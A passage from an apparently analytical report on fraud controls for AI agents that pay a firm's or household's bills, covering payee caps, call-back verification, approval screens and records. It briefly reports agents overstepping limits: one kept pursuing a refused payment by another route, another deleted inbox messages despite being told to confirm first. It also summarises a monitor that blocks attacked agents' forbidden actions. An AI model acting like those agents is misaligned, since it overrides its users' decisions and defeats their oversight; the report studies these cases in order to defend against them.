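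Two such frauds in a month would be exceptional for a small firm, so what a policy saves in a month like that must also cover its cost in quiet months. Approving 400 genuine bills costs $800 a month, which is worthwhile only if a month this bad occurs at least every three months or so. Approving first payments to new payees costs $80 a month and breaks even with one such month about every three years. The cap also costs $80 a month if it leads to eight genuine calls, and breaks even with one such month every 14 years. If all 40 new suppliers eventually need a call, the cap costs $400 a month and breaks even with one such month every three years or slightly less.

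The firm shouldn't expect to get much of a loss back. In AFP's survey, 24% of organisations with revenue below $1 billion that had experienced payments fraud recovered none of the lost money, and another 24% recovered less than a tenth.

Holding a payment can also hurt genuine suppliers. A plumber with a $3,000 bill may need the money this week. If he charges 1.5% for late payment, the delay costs the firm $45, and eight such late payments a month would cost $360. The agent can avoid most of this by requesting the call when the invoice arrives instead of when it falls due. AFP recommends setting standard turnaround times for payments and looking closely at any request to pay faster.

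Mistaken refusals could do more damage, because a refusal blocks the payee. If the owner refused 14% of harmless requests, as volunteers did with the fullest display, she would block about six of her 40 genuine new suppliers each month. The real number would probably be lower, but a refusal should still lead to a call-back rather than a permanent ban.

### What the cap misses

The cap applies only to new payees, so a fraudster can get around it by posing as an existing one. Suppose he takes over the mailbox of a supplier the firm has paid for years and sends a $9,000 invoice with new bank details. If the software recognises suppliers by name, the cap won't apply to the payment. This method is common. In AFP's survey, 39% of organisations reported receiving genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. One respondent described a mailbox takeover in which the new bank details were already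 in the system before the treasury team could confirm them.

The software should therefore treat every account number the firm has never paid as a new payee, whatever name is attached to it. It then holds the $9,000 until someone makes a call. One call in five fails, so the average saving is $7,200.

A thief who controls the supplier's real bank account is harder to stop. He can send a false invoice with the usual account number, and a call to check the account would confirm the number. The firm's best chance is to notice that the bill is unusual. If the supplier normally charges about $1,200 a month, a limit of $2,000 would send a $9,000 invoice to the employee who supposedly placed the order.

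Fraudsters can also spread a theft over many accounts. Ten payments of $900 to ten new payees would each fall under the cap. An overall limit on payments to unchecked payees would contain the loss. If the firm's 32 smaller new suppliers charge an average of $300 a month each, the firm pays them about $2,200 a week in total. A shared limit of $3,000 a week would seldom delay their payments and would let through at most three of the $900 payments in any week.

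### A call-back the fraudster can't answer

The one-in-five failure rate is an assumption, and no measured rate appears to exist. Call-backs do fail, usually because of how people carry them out.

Ellis (2022), in *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach*, describes a payment that the city of Portland, Oregon, meant for a nonprofit building affordable housing. The city treasurer noticed that the name on the receiving account didn't match and asked housing officials to make sure they had "spoken to someone known to them" at the nonprofit. Two officials told her the details were correct, so she released the money. The confirmation had come from the fraudster, who was posing by email as the nonprofit's treasury manager and controlled a city employee's mailbox.

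The city discovered the theft a month later, after a second attempt. It still owed the nonprofit $1.4 million, so it made the payment again, and it expected to recover only about $500,000 from insurance. The treasurer had spotted the right clue and asked the right question, but she relied on her colleagues' word that they had checked.

In other cases nobody makes the call. The New Mexico Office of the State Auditor (2024) describes a school district whose finance department changed the payment details for a request of about $1.4 million without making the verbal check its procedures required. The district learned of the attack after its bank questioned a message sent ahead of the transfer.

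JPMorgan Chase's *Defending against business email compromise* gives rules that address both failures. Staff should always call the supplier and never ask the supplier to call them, because a fraudster reading the supplier's email would know to make that call. They should speak to the person responsible for the change, because a junior employee might email a manager to check, and the fraudster might control the manager's mailbox. Someone should then confirm that the call took place.

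The caller should rely on having dialled the right number, because a familiar voice is no longer much reassurance. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

For a new supplier, the firm has no existing phone number on file, and a fraudster can set up a company with a working phone and confirm that it is owed $9,000. The first call should therefore go to the colleague who supposedly ordered the goods. A colleague who did order them can provide the number used to place the order. If nobody ordered them, the firm can refuse to pay without contacting the supplier. This advice is a judgement about how such frauds work, and no study has tested it.

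### What the approval screen should show

Software should stop what it can before a person sees a request. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues used an automatic monitor that tracked where an agent's files came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rules or that it couldn't assess. The monitor reduced the number of attacks in which the agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The test used small models and simulated tasks, but the result supports asking a person mainly about cases that a rule can't settle.

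When the $9,000 invoice does reach a person, the screen should show the following.

| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amount and account | $9,000 to the account ending 4471 | Evidence: volunteers refused more bad requests when they saw exact details (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Original order and relevant history | No matching order; account number taken from an email on 3 June | Evidence: they refused more again with the user's instructions and a full log |
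| Combined effect in one sentence | This would send $9,000 to an account the firm has never paid | Weak evidence: the further rise in refusals could be chance |
| Name of the account holder | J. Mercer, not Harlow Fittings | Judgement, supported by the Portland case |
| Whether the firm can get the money back | Probably not, once sent | Judgement |
| Anything still unchecked | Nobody has called the supplier | Judgement |

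Businesses can already get some of this information. Oracle's *Bank Account Validation Service*, for example, shows approvers whether an account is open and belongs to the supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing whether a software agent's action can be undone, but doesn't test the idea.

The one-sentence summary needs care because people may trust it without checking. Hossain and colleagues built their summaries from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and linked each claim to the events behind it. They call for a study of whether people notice when a summary is wrong. The summaries didn't help volunteers reject bad requests that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with a summary and 7 of 30 with a plain log. For a payment, fixed code should write the summary from the payment instruction and the firm's bank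 records.

### Who approves, and what happens if nobody answers

| Question | Rule for this firm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the call? | An employee who didn't receive the invoice or the change of details | Judgement |
| Who releases a held payment? | The owner, after reading the record of the call | Judgement, supported by the Portland case |
| When does a second person approve? | Above $5,000, using a separate log-in | Judgement: evidence on second checkers is mixed |
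| What happens if nobody answers? | The payment stays on hold, a deputy gets the request after one working day, and it expires after ten | Judgement |
| What does a refusal block? | Every payment to that account, and any other attempt to pay the same invoice | Judgement |

When an owner is on holiday, it is better to have a deputy who can approve held payments, such as an electricity bill, than to have the software release them when nobody responds. If one held fraud in ten went unanswered and the software then paid it, the average saving from the cap would fall from $13,680 to about $12,310. The saving could fall further if fraudsters sent invoices when owners were likely to be away, such as in August.

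The payment software has to enforce refusals, so that an agent that can't pay the $9,000 by bank transfer can't try the firm's card instead. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Yan recounts a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

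### Which records to keep

For each payment, the firm should keep the invoice, the original order, the source of the account number and the running total at the time. If a person approved the payment, the firm should also keep their name, the time of approval and a copy of the screen they saw. The call record should give the number dialled, where that number came from and who answered. Portland's treasurer would have learned more from those three facts than from being told that the details were correct.

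Choosing these records is mostly a matter of judging which facts will decide a dispute. Comparing them with the bank statement every morning is better supported, because that kind of check exposed both of Citibank's errors.

The firm can also replace the borrowed catch rates with rates from its own records. Once a month, somebody could submit a false invoice that pays into an account the firm controls. Twelve tests a year are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 17% from 10%, but enough to distinguish 17% from 76%, since the owner would catch about two false invoices at 17% and nine at 76%. The same person could test the call-backs by sending a false change of bank details and seeing whether anyone dials the number in the email.

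### What changes for a household

A family's agent might pay 12 bills a month, nearly all to companies it has paid before and perhaps one to somebody new. Approving the first payment to each new payee would mean about one request a month, too few to tire anyone. The risk is that the family approves a payment too hastily. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each.

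Standing rules help little if they only send the decision back to the person. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules set 114 of 140 to "ask". The agent then took 148 actions that nobody had requested, 133 of which people had approved when asked. Rules set to "never" blocked another 31 actions without anyone having to decide at the time.

A household should therefore also have a fixed cap on payments to new payees, perhaps $200 until somebody has called to verify the payee. If human approval catches 17% of false bills, it saves an average of $510 on a false roofing bill for $3,000. The cap saves an average of $2,400 on the same bill if one call in five fails to expose the fraud. The family can usually find a reliable phone number on an old bill or ask the family member who hired the roofer.

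There may be no deputy or second approver. A couple can agree that both will review anything over $1,000, but a person living alone has to rely more on the cap and on keeping little money in the account the agent uses. It also makes sense to have the agent pay new sellers by credit card where possible, since those charges are easier to dispute. If a roofer takes only bank transfers, that is the payment to call about.
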